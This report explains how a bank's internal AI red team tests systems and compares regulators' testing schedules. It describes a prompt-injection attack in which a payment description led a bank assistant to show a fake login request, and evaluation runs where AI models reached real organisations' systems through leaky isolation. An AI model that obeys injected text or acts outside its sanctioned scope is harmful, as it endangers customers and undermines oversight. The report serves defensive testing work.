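# Responsibilities of an enterprise AI red team: testing before release, after material changes, at set intervals and on demand

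## What an enterprise AI red team does

An enterprise AI red team tries to make its own firm's AI systems fail or cause harm, so that the firm can fix the faults before customers or criminals find them. It acts with the authority of each system's owner. An AI system here means the whole product in use, including the model (often a large language model, which is a program that produces text in reply to text) and the instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and human checks around it. The examples below come mostly from banking. The method should carry over to hospitals or energy companies, though the harms and the regulators differ.

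The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is stricter about who may do the testing. It refers to third-party evaluation, a condition an in-house team meets only in the weak sense that its members did not build the system they attack. Everyday usage is looser than either definition. At a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, testers from companies, government and universities generally agreed that red teaming involves attacking the system and that it did not yet have established best practices.

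### From war games to banks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran exercises for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for much the same work.

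Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that point. By July 2024 every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom added that firms that only deploy a model can do it too, even small ones, since an exercise may consist of one person looking at a handful of harms. In finance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists red teaming as a step in ongoing testing and describes it as assigning staff to try to "break"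 the system.

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from, which was to question plans and the assumptions behind them. Most AI red teams instead attack a finished model. This criticism matters for a bank because weaknesses are often easiest to remove during design.

### Testing a whole system on a supplier's model

A laboratory that tests a new model has to consider everyone who might use it. Its testers ask, for instance, whether the model would help someone make a chemical weapon, and they cannot know which products other firms will build it into. A bank has a narrower question but a more complicated system to test. It needs to know whether anyone can get a particular assistant, with access to the bank's customer records and a specific set of permissions, to do harm.

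Testing the model alone cannot settle that. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testing only the model would not reveal faults that arise from the exchange. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that an attacker targets the weakest component, whether it is AI or ordinary software. They add that individually safe parts can be unsafe in combination, and that a system with insecure parts can still be secure if the right controls surround them.

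The second half of that observation matters to a deploying firm because the firm usually cannot repair the model and often cannot inspect it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data and methodology a bank would have for a model of its own. The Financial Stability Board adds that the bank remains accountable for the outcome. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns that providers can retrain a model or edit its hidden instructions without notice, and that its behaviour can then shift even though the bank has changed nothing. So an enterprise red team sees only the model's inputs and outputs, but it can read the bank's own instructions, logs and access rules, which an outside attacker would have to guess.

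An agent is an AI system that can produce text and also use tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund. Prompt injection is text in a system's input, or in a document the system reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

A test at the Dutch digital bank bunq shows how little an attacker may need. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending €0.02 to a customer account with instructions written in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description too, then displayed a false request to log in again inside the bank's own app. The bank's filters missed the text because it resembled an ordinary payment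 description and became dangerous only once the model read it as part of its task. The report comes from a security company that sells protection for AI agents, and it describes a controlled demonstration, not a theft, but the mechanism is clear enough to be credible without relying on the company's word.

One remedy Vissers and Van hamme discuss is keeping payment descriptions from the model unless a question requires them. An older kind of red team, which sat in on the design, might have asked why the assistant needed the description field at all.

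### An invented example: the bank assistant

The later sections follow one imaginary system, a customer assistant in a retail bank's app. It reads account data, answers questions and can order replacement cards, which makes it an agent.

| Part | In the bank assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | A large language model that an outside supplier runs on its own computers |
| Instructions | The bank's two pages on tone, forbidden topics and when to hand over to staff |
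| Data sources | The customer's balance and last 90 days of transactions, payment descriptions included; the bank's fee sheets and help articles |
| Tools | One: order a replacement card, which blocks the old card at once |
| Permissions | Read access to the signed-in customer's account only; cards go only to the address on file |
| Filters | One program that screens incoming text for attacks, another that screens replies for other people's data |
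| Human checks | Staff approve any card order to which an older statistical model gives a high fraud score |

The assistant could show one customer another's balance, or pass on a criminal's message as the bank's own. It could order a card that nobody asked for, which would block the old card and might leave a customer abroad without money. It could misstate a fee or the deadline for disputing a payment. It might also serve some customers worse than others, such as those who write in a language the testers never tried. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is still limited to English.

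The bank should write such a list before anyone starts attacking. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current practice tends to focus on harms that are easy to measure, match a compliance requirement or have been in the news. The blocked card abroad does not fit any of these descriptions.

A firm assigns each system a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, based on the harm its failure could cause. The Federal Reserve's guidance uses a similar concept for models, called materiality, which combines how much business depends on a model with the importance of its purpose. The bank assistant belongs in the high tier because it serves the public, reads private financial records and can take actions. If it had no account access or card tool and answered only from published fee sheets, it might belong in the medium tier. The tier determines how much testing a system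 gets, so a system placed in too low a tier will be tested too little.

The tier goes into the AI inventory, the firm's register of its AI systems, along with each system's owner, purpose and components. According to the Financial Stability Board, some large banks keep their inventories in dedicated software, while some with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. For agents, banks have added the tools each agent can reach and the safeguards on it. A red team depends on the inventory because a system missing from it never comes up for testing. If an entry omits the card tool, the testers will attack the system as a chatbot when they should be attacking it as an agent.

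### What other kinds of testing catch

CISA treats red teaming as part of a broader set of activities it calls testing, evaluation, verification and validation. These activities overlap, but each finds some faults more readily than the others do.

Model validation is independent checking that a model is sound and fit for its intended use. The Federal Reserve describes it as examining the model's design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Validating the fraud score in the bank assistant might show that it runs too low for customers who joined in the past six months, because the developers built it on older accounts. A red team could spend weeks testing through the chat window without noticing this. The Fed's guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers the fraud score but not the language model used alongside it.

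In a penetration test, specialists try to break into software and networks through errors in code or configuration. They might bypass the assistant, send a request straight to the card-ordering service, and discover that the service never checks whether the customer number in the request belongs to the person who has signed in. Testers who only talk to the assistant would miss this. Sinha and colleagues think AI and cyber red teams should merge. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, in which none of the cyber papers noted an attack on an AI component and none of the AI papers reported scanning for ordinary software weaknesses or exploiting them. Their opponents reply that AI is different enough that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it at a time of rapid change. That may be true of research on models, but the case for merging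 looks stronger for a bank, since a thief who wants a card will take whichever route is open.

A benchmark test uses the same fixed list of prompts for every model, which makes the results comparable but leaves out any attack its authors didn't think of. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 questions about fees through two versions of the supplier's model, and the old version answers 970 correctly and the new one 930. Red teamers would probably miss this drop of four percentage points because they change their prompts as they go and pursue whatever looks promising.

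Monitoring tracks a system in live use and is especially useful for catching faults that did not exist during testing. For example, if the bank raises its overdraft rate in March and someone forgets to replace the old fee sheet, monitoring can detect the rise in complaints about wrong quotes over the following week. The methods are still unsettled. NIST (2026) reviewed the literature and held three workshops on monitoring after deployment, and found repeated calls for more guidance.

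Internal auditors examine whether the firm's checks work and whether people follow them. An auditor might find that the card tool went live on 3 June, but the red team's report of 20 May covered a version without it. In that case, the testers made no mistake, but the bank relied on their work for a system that nobody had tested.

The red team covers the remaining harm, which someone has to cause on purpose. The two-cent transfer at bunq exploited no coding error and matched no standard question, and monitoring could not have detected it until a criminal tried it. NIST (2025) combined model testing, red teaming and field testing as complementary methods in a pilot evaluation, and a bank has the same reason to use several methods.

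### How the work fits into the firm

Many regulated firms divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. For the bank assistant, the first line is the retail department that runs it, the second is the risk and compliance staff who oversee that department, and the third is internal audit. The Financial Stability Board wants testing kept separate from development under any such arrangement, though firms differ on where the red team should report.

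The team's main product is the finding, which records a fault, its severity and the steps that reproduce it. Reproducing a fault is harder than in ordinary software because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers therefore repeat an attack and report its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the stated harmful result. If an injected payment description triggers a card order in 3 of 50 attempts, the rate is 6 per cent, and a criminal who pays two cents per attempt can afford to keep trying until one succeeds.

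The system's owner then fixes the fault or asks for a risk acceptance, which is a named person's recorded decision to run the system with the fault unfixed. Risk acceptances are often needed with AI. Sinha and colleagues observe that a small code change often fixes a software fault, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. The practical fix is usually outside the model. The bank cannot guarantee that the model will never obey a stray instruction, but it can make the card service wait until the customer presses a button.

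*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that testers first search freely for attacks, then turn selected successful ones into repeatable test cases. These join the regression suite, a stored set of tests that the firm runs again after each change to check whether old faults have returned or new ones have appeared.

### The four occasions for testing

A pre-production evaluation takes place before a system is released to users. For the bank assistant, it is the last chance to find a fault before customers' money is at risk.

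The team tests again after a material change, meaning one large enough that earlier results may no longer hold. A new version of the supplier's model would count, as would a second tool that lets the assistant change a customer's address.

In a periodic review, the red team examines a deployed system at set intervals, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. The review can reveal small changes that added up unnoticed, and attack methods that did not exist at release.

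A bespoke engagement is a one-off exercise in response to a particular threat, incident or request. For example, a bank that read about bunq in April 2026 could have run one the same afternoon by sending two cents to one of its own test accounts.

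## What regulators ask for, and whether rules should fix the schedule

Financial regulators mostly agree that a firm should examine an AI system before release and after important changes, but they disagree about whether reviews should also follow a fixed schedule. A committee advising India's central bank wants red teaming of the riskier systems at least every six months. US banking agencies dropped a fixed yearly review for ordinary models in April 2026 and require no particular interval for generative AI. Most of the published texts are advice, so a bank has to check whether each one is legally binding as well as its content.

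### India's six-month interval

The most specific advice comes from India. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's bank regulator, announced a committee to write a framework for responsible AI in finance. Its eight members included two professors of computing, a lawyer, an executive of HDFC Bank and the head of security AI research at Microsoft India. The committee reported in August 2025.

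In Recommendation 20, the RBI committee formally advises regulated firms to set up structured red teaming across the whole life of an AI system, with a frequency and intensity proportionate to risk. It adds that firms should consider extra tests in response to new threats and changes, but does not specify a fixed interval between tests.

Under paragraph 4.4.60, part of the explanation leading up to the recommendation, firms with medium-risk or high-risk applications should carry out red teaming at least every six months, and firms with low-risk ones at least before deployment. Firms should also test before every major model update, after someone detects a vulnerability, and when the operating environment or regulatory requirements change. They should record what they found and what they did about it, and let auditors and supervisors see the record.

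Read literally, the paragraph requires a test before deployment only for low-risk applications. The committee almost certainly did not mean this, because it says elsewhere that firms with high-risk uses should look for adversarial weaknesses before deployment. The paragraph also leaves unclear whether an incident at another firm counts as a detected vulnerability. The "evolving threats" in Recommendation 20 probably cover such incidents, but a bank that wanted to avoid testing could argue otherwise.

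The committee says it wants red teaming because the harm an AI system does is sometimes visible only after it has affected several people. It does not explain why the interval should be six months rather than three or twelve. Convenience may be part of the reason, because the committee also wants firms to update their AI inventories every six months, and a firm could do both jobs together.

The report is not binding. Its recommendations become obligations only if the RBI writes them into its own rules, probably through its Master Directions, the documents that set out firms' duties. An annex to the report covers AI-specific additions to these directions. The committee marked red teaming as a medium-term task. If a bank in India followed the advice in full, it would red-team the customer assistant from the previous section, a high-tier system, at least twice a year, and again before each major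 new version of the supplier's model.

### The United States drops a yearly review

US supervisors have moved in the opposite direction. Their 2011 guidance on models told banks to review each one "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", as quoted on the website of ContrarianAI, a vendor. The review checked whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still sufficient. The guidance set a fixed schedule for these reviews, though they were not red teaming.

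On 17 April 2026 the old text was replaced by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's news release (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the new text principles-based and more flexible. The compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Orrick, lists fixed validation cycles among the requirements removed. How often a bank reviews a model should now depend on the model's risk.

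The new guidance, though, sets no frequency for the systems that AI red teams mostly attack, because it leaves out generative and agentic AI. Davis Polk (2026) reports that the agencies called these "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised to ask the industry for information about them "in the near future". The guidance's idea of "effective challenge" would carry over easily to language models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who have enough standing in the firm to get things changed, which is much like what a good red team does.

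*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker, supports the exclusion but objects to the gap it left. It argues that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, and that the OCC was right to stop this. But examiners, the officials who inspect banks, will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI, and the bank no longer has guidance on what a good answer looks like.

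According to the same piece, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. A bank may therefore have less freedom in practice than the word "guidance" suggests.

### An examiner's guide to "super intelligence"

The OCC issued part of a replacement on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers an ordinary customer chatbot and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

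The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners. It has sixteen components, and the one on testing belongs to a group called "assurance", which concerns evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. The wording is permissive throughout. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. According to the same summary, a bank may record a system's purpose and assess its risk before deployment and again after a material change. These are two of the four occasions for red teaming, but the OCC links them to documenting and classifying a system, not to red teaming.

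The framework is more useful for deciding which systems deserve the most attention. The OCC says a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how closely people supervise it, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By that reasoning, the bank assistant belongs in the high tier more because of its card tool than because of the power of its model.

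The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and banks do not have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out that it still gives banks insight into what examiners may consider, including testing. A bank with an upcoming inspection therefore has good reason to read it.

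### International advice and a European law

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation report, which was open for comment until 22 July, offers a "menu" of twelve sound practices. The Board says it does not intend them as an international standard, and under its charter its decisions create no legal obligations. It advises firms to apply the practices proportionately, with more robust versions for large, complex or highly connected institutions and for AI in critical functions.

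In the report, the Board lists tests of how agents behave and interact with other agents, before and after deployment. It also suggests red teaming to find out whether the controls around a system work and whether the system resists prompt injection and model inversion, an attack that recovers private training data from a model's answers. When a system changes dynamically, firms should keep their testing comprehensive, write new tests where needed and monitor more often. Firms should scale all of these measures to materiality and risk.

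Similarly, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that would scale a firm's controls to its size and to the risk of its AI use. MindForge, a consortium of financial firms that works with the authority, has been writing practical material to go with the guidelines.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms that the authorities designate to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, skilled attackers use intelligence about real criminals to imitate an attack on the firm's live systems. The authorities can ask a particular firm to test more or less often. The law covers a firm's critical functions and does not single out AI, so a bank could pass several of these tests without anyone attacking its chatbot. The Financial Stability Board says threat-led tests could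 include AI scenarios in future, but that the ethical, legal and practical implications need more work first.

The table shows what each text asks for in a system like the bank assistant, with its language model and card tool.

| Source | Legal force | Before release | After a change | At intervals | On demand | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI committee, August 2025 | Advice to the RBI and to firms | Explicit for low risk, implied for the rest | Before major model updates; when the operating environment changes | At least every six months for medium and high risk | After a detected vulnerability or new regulatory requirements | Left open in the red-teaming paragraph |
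| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance | Language model out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Aid for examiners; sets no expectations for banks | Bank may document purpose and assess risk | Bank may do both again | Frequency of testing may depend on materiality | Internal reports may cover incidents | Independence may depend on materiality |
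| Financial Stability Board, June 2026 | Non-binding consultation | Red teaming of agents | New tests where needed, more monitoring | Testing after deployment, in proportion to risk | Firms share news of incidents and near-misses | Often with the developers' help |
| EU threat-led tests | Binding on designated firms | Outside this rule | Outside this rule | At least every three years | Authority may change the frequency | Outside testers for the most significant banks; others may use their own for two tests in three |

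The texts agree that a single test before release is not enough. They differ mainly on whether a regulator should set a maximum interval between tests, and on who decides when an event is serious enough to require another one.

### The case for a fixed schedule

If a firm tests "in proportion to risk", its staff have to decide how risky the system is, which changes count as material and how long the next test can wait. Each decision may look sensible at the time. The bank might put its assistant in the medium tier because card orders go only to the address on file, treat a new version of the model as routine because the supplier calls it a minor update, and postpone a review because the team is busy with a product launch. The assistant could then go two years without a red-team test, and nobody would have broken the bank's policy.

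A fixed interval removes one of those decisions. If the last exercise ended on 20 May and the interval is six months, the next is due by 20 November, and an auditor can check that without making any judgment about language models. This matters a good deal in a firm where the people who want a product to stay live outrank the people who test it.

Proportionate testing is also circular. A bank needs to know how much harm a system could do before it can decide how hard to test it, and red teaming is one of the main ways to find out. If the bank wrongly believes the card tool is harmless, it will test the assistant lightly and will probably go on believing it. A compulsory minimum gives the bank a chance to discover that it chose the wrong tier.

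The bank does not know about every change, and I think this is at least as strong an argument for testing at set intervals as all the others combined.

A test that depends on a trigger happens only if somebody notices the trigger. The Indian committee asks for red teaming before every major model update, but a bank that rents its model from a supplier may learn of an update only afterwards, or never. Testing at set intervals doesn't depend on the supplier telling the bank about updates.

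The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms through member associations in Europe, Asia and North America, opposes fixed rules. But in its reply to the Financial Stability Board, GFMA (2026) accepts that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards, and it wants suppliers to disclose material model changes promptly. It proposes continuous monitoring in live use. Monitoring would help, but it mostly records what users and attackers have already done, so it would not have revealed the problem with the two-cent transfer at bunq until someone sent one.

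### The case for leaving it to the firm

A system's risk can change between six-monthly exercises. Suppose the red team finishes testing the bank assistant on 1 March and the supplier releases a new version of the model on 15 March. A bank that relied on the calendar alone would run the new version for 24 weeks before testing it on 1 September. Over the same period, a medium-risk tool that sorts incoming letters and has not changed would get a second exercise much like its first. The Indian paragraph sets the same minimum interval for both systems, although a failure of the assistant could do far more harm.

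Every compulsory exercise uses some of testers' limited time. The Financial Stability Board expects firms to consider what resources their checks need and whether the checks can scale as the number of AI uses grows. In cyber resilience, GFMA fears that firms will put complex and untested measures ahead of basic controls that still need work. The same could happen with red teaming if a team spent its time on overdue reviews while known faults went unrepaired.

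GFMA broadly supports the Board's draft because it is flexible. Its members have reason to prefer flexibility, since they would pay for compulsory tests and have to answer to supervisors for missing one. GFMA asks the Board to avoid prescriptive rules, especially on testing, and to label its case studies clearly as examples so that supervisors do not turn them into requirements. It also complains that supervisors in different countries already have different expectations and even define terms differently. A bank with branches in Mumbai, Frankfurt and New York could have to keep three testing schedules for one assistant.

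GFMA's warning that rigid, technology-specific expectations "would quickly become obsolete" is a poor argument against setting a testing interval in regulation, because "every six months" doesn't refer to any technology. The warning does justify leaving out a list of attack techniques, which would be out of date within months.

GFMA also says that firms are best placed to decide what is material, and that for lower-risk uses the business line could test and monitor without the second line of defence. Each idea is reasonable by itself, but together they would let the department that runs a system decide that it is low-risk and then be the only one to test it, which worries supporters of fixed rules.

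Companies that sell testing have the opposite interest to GFMA's, since each compulsory exercise is a possible sale. Their arguments for short intervals deserve the same skepticism.

### What an interval can and cannot guarantee

A rule can fix the date of a test much more easily than its quality. Ofcom meant to encourage small firms when it said that an exercise may consist of one person looking at a handful of harms, but such an exercise is also the easiest way to comply with a six-month rule.

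Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *T* be the number of months between tests and *p* the chance that a test finds a particular fault. If the fault appears at a random moment, it waits *T*/2 months on average for the next test. Each test that misses it adds another *T* months, and the expected number of misses is (1 − *p*)/*p*. The average time the fault stays undiscovered is therefore

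*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Interval | Chance that a test finds the fault | Average time undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 17 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 12 months | 80% | 9 months |
| 12 months | 90% | 7.3 months |

A yearly exercise that finds 80 per cent of faults leaves a fault undiscovered for as long, on average, as a half-yearly one that finds 50 per cent, and for much less time than a half-yearly one that finds 30 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the comparison holds for any system. Splitting the same effort into shorter exercises can still be better. Two independent tests that each find half the faults would together find 75 per cent. A single yearly test that finds 75 per cent would leave a fault undiscovered for ten months on average, compared with nine for the two half-yearly tests. The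 yearly exercise is better only if the extra time lets testers find faults that two shorter exercises would miss.

The formula also makes every team's testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes each test has an independent chance of finding a fault. A team that attacks the assistant only in English will keep missing a fault that appears only in Polish, however often the rule requires a test.

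A rule that sets an interval for testing but not its depth might achieve very little. Recommendation 20 in the Indian report is better on this point than the paragraph people are likely to quote, because it calls for both the intensity and the frequency of testing to rise with risk.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Neither side has offered much evidence. The Indian committee gives no data to support its six-month interval, and GFMA argues from principle. The most useful missing figure is the share of serious faults that enter a system through changes the firm knows about. If that share is 90%, a bank that tests promptly after each known change needs scheduled tests to catch only the other 10%. If the share is 50%, it needs them to catch half, and the case for a compulsory interval is much stronger.

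Banks could start collecting that number now. For each finding, the red team would record on which of the four testing occasions it found the fault, and its best estimate of when the fault first appeared. The team could date many faults from logs of the bank's own changes, and others by repeating the attack on an earlier version of the model, if the supplier still offers one.

Measuring *p* takes a little more effort. Someone outside the red team could plant known weaknesses, such as a reply filter that ignores one data field, in a test copy of the assistant and count how many the testers find. Repeating this a few times would show whether a two-day exercise finds nearly as much as a two-week one.

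A supervisor could go further and run a trial. It might take several hundred comparable medium-risk systems across many banks, randomly assign half to six-monthly testing and half to yearly testing, and compare how long serious faults stayed open. It would have to make sure that the yearly group's tests were no worse. Serious faults are probably too rare for one bank to learn much from its own results, so the supervisor would need to pool them. The RBI committee has proposed a sector-wide repository that would record high-risk uses and AI failures without identifying firms, and such a repository could hold the trial data.

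To test separately whether firms can be trusted to set their own tiers, a supervisor could give independent assessors a sample of AI inventory entries with the tiers hidden and ask them to classify each system. If the assessors regularly put systems in a higher tier than the banks did, the case for letting firms set their own tiers would look much weaker.

Until such evidence exists, a compromise seems sensible for high-tier systems. A rule could require tests before release and after material changes, and let the firm choose the interval for its regular tests up to a stated maximum. The firm could exceed that maximum only if it gave written reasons that its supervisor could read. The EU's threat-led tests already have a default interval that can be adjusted, though by the authority rather than the firm. For a low-risk tool that drafts internal notes, compulsory tests at set intervals would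 probably not find enough to justify their expense.

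## Testing before release

Before release, a firm can still change almost anything about an AI system, and no customer has relied on it yet. This is the strongest reason for a red team to spend most of its time on testing at this stage. Suppose testers discover two weeks before launch that a payment description can steer the bank assistant. A developer can stop sending that field to the model, and the testers can repeat the attack to check the fix, all within a day or two. If the bank discovers the same fault six months after launch, it has to make the same change and also work out which customers saw false messages, warn them, perhaps compensate them, and explain itself to its supervisor. Some harms, such as one customer reading another's balance, cannot be undone.

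Refusing to go ahead is also easiest before release, because the old way of working still exists. A bank that has launched an assistant and cut its call-centre staff no longer has that fallback. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the simpler model already in use. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent production data. The bank postponed it and kept the old one. Those tests measured performance, but postponing the model because of a red team's findings would have been just as easy, since nothing depended on it yet.

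The bank's testers are also the only people with access to the system until launch. After that, anyone who can send a customer a two-cent payment can attack it as often as they like.

After the first material change, customers may no longer be using the system that the testers attacked, so the results of testing before release may not apply. Faults in the original design often survive such changes, though, and the firm can fix them most cheaply before release.

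### From the inventory to a list of attackers

Intake begins when a system's owner asks for a release date. The red team compares the system with its entry in the AI inventory. The Financial Stability Board suggests that an entry cover approved and prohibited uses, data sources, dependencies on suppliers and other systems, and the people accountable. FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks* turns a similar list into questions about the system's purpose, its data, the consequences of its output, the law and possible attacks. The answers go into a matrix that lists each risk with the control meant to contain it.

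Suppose the bank assistant's entry mentions the help articles but omits that 40 staff can edit them. Any of the 40 could plant an instruction that the model will read. Intake produces a corrected description of the system, which the owner signs, and a first version of the matrix.

The team then scopes the work by risk tier. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes a system's materiality (its importance to the firm) from its risk, and points out that an agent with a trivial job can do serious harm if it can reach sensitive data. For example, the team should thoroughly test a tool that books meeting rooms if it can also read every employee's mailbox.

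Testing effort can rise steeply with a system's exposure. *Control 2.20*, an unofficial procedure for US financial firms on a personal GitHub page, calls for only basic prompt-injection tests before release of a personal assistant, but a full red-team programme, including a yearly assessment by outsiders, for a customer-facing system. In the invented bank, a high-tier system might get two testers for three weeks, a medium-tier one a single tester for four days, and a low-tier one an afternoon of automated attacks. Scoping produces a test plan that states what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone, who gave permission and which results would stop the release.

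The next step is the threat model, which lists who might cause harm, what they can access, what they want and what constrains them. For the bank assistant, it might look like this.

| Who | What they can reach | What they want | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a bank account | Payment descriptions | A false message or an unwanted card order | Two cents per payment |
| Signed-in customer | Chat window | Another customer's data | The bank knows who they are |
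| Thief with an unlocked phone | Chat window and card tool | Account details, or a blocked card | Minutes until the owner notices |
| Employee who edits help articles | Text the model reads for every customer | Customers sent to a false phone number | The bank logs each edit |
| Honest customer writing in Polish | Chat window | An answer | Nothing, because the harm is accidental |

### Turning uses into test scenarios

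A scenario turns a threat into something a tester can carry out. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) describe one method for writing scenarios in finance in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. The researchers, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed 17 experts from the US financial sector. Some worked at institutions among the country's five largest, and others at an industry cybersecurity non-profit. Each video call included two to four colleagues from one organisation and typically lasted an hour. The researchers used a worksheet to cover the use of AI, the sector, the people affected, intended outcomes, good and bad effects, and measures of success.

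The experts named six uses:

- defending against cyberattacks
- helping programmers
- assembling financial-crime cases
- filing reports of suspicious activity
- drafting credit memos
- supporting call-centre staff

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally a narrative and an objective for the red team. Researchers checked the output of each step before starting the next, so that a misconceived title would not affect the later steps. In one call-centre scenario, AI controls which customer records staff can open during a call. In another, it helps staff resolve disputed transactions.

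Every use the experts named was internal, which leaves a large gap for a bank that wants to test a public chatbot. Choong and colleagues suggest that the experts may have hesitated to discuss customer-facing systems, or that the industry's aversion to risk explains the gap. The risk categories came mainly from one NIST document, and an AI model working from a standard list will probably miss unusual cases like the card blocked while its owner is abroad. The paper also reports no attack on a working system, so it gives no evidence that testers would find more faults with these scenarios than with a list they wrote themselves.

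Choong and colleagues also offer a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, though they have not yet formally tested it with experts. Its questions for judging a red-team objective repeat, apparently by mistake, those about whether the use case is clear. More useful are its questions about what a scenario assumes about an attacker's abilities, motives and constraints, and how a different attacker would change the approach.

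In one possible scenario for the bank assistant, Marta, a customer travelling in Lisbon, asks what she has spent this week. A stranger has sent her two cents with an instruction in the payment description. The tester has to make the assistant order a replacement card that Marta does not want. An attempt succeeds if the card service receives an order, whatever the assistant writes in the chat.

That last sentence lets two testers agree on the result. The bank's team might write 24 such scenarios, each with a success condition that somebody else could check.

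### Keeping the test away from real systems

A successful attack on an agent makes it take an action. If testers trigger a card order in the live app, for example, they block a real customer's card, so a firm has a duty to isolate its tests before starting them.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests called for an attack on a fictional target inside a sealed environment. One outside partner had built all the environments, and a misconfiguration had left them open to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

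According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the open connection arose from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, and neither knew of it until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. The review found three incidents across six runs but missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August. In one of the tests, the partner had given the fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

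In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default, connected only to the model, and somebody to verify this before every evaluation. The instructions for each test should state which systems are in scope, and a live monitor should end any run that goes outside them.

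A bank can apply the same precautions on a smaller scale. It could build a copy of the assistant with 50 invented customers, a simulated payment system, and a stand-in card service that records orders but prints no cards. Its only outside connection would be to the supplier's model. Before each session, a tester would try to open a public website from inside the copy and order a card for an invented customer. The website must not open, and the order must get no further than the stand-in. Both checks would take five minutes, and the team would keep a dated record of them.

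Isolation makes tests less realistic, however. FS-ISAC, which shares threat information among financial firms, advises them to align their testing and production environments. If the stand-in card service accepts orders that the real one would refuse, the testers will report faults that do not exist, and if it is stricter, they will miss real ones. The team should therefore keep the real instructions, filters and permission rules, and replace only the parts that could cause harm outside the test.

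### Attacks by hand and by machine

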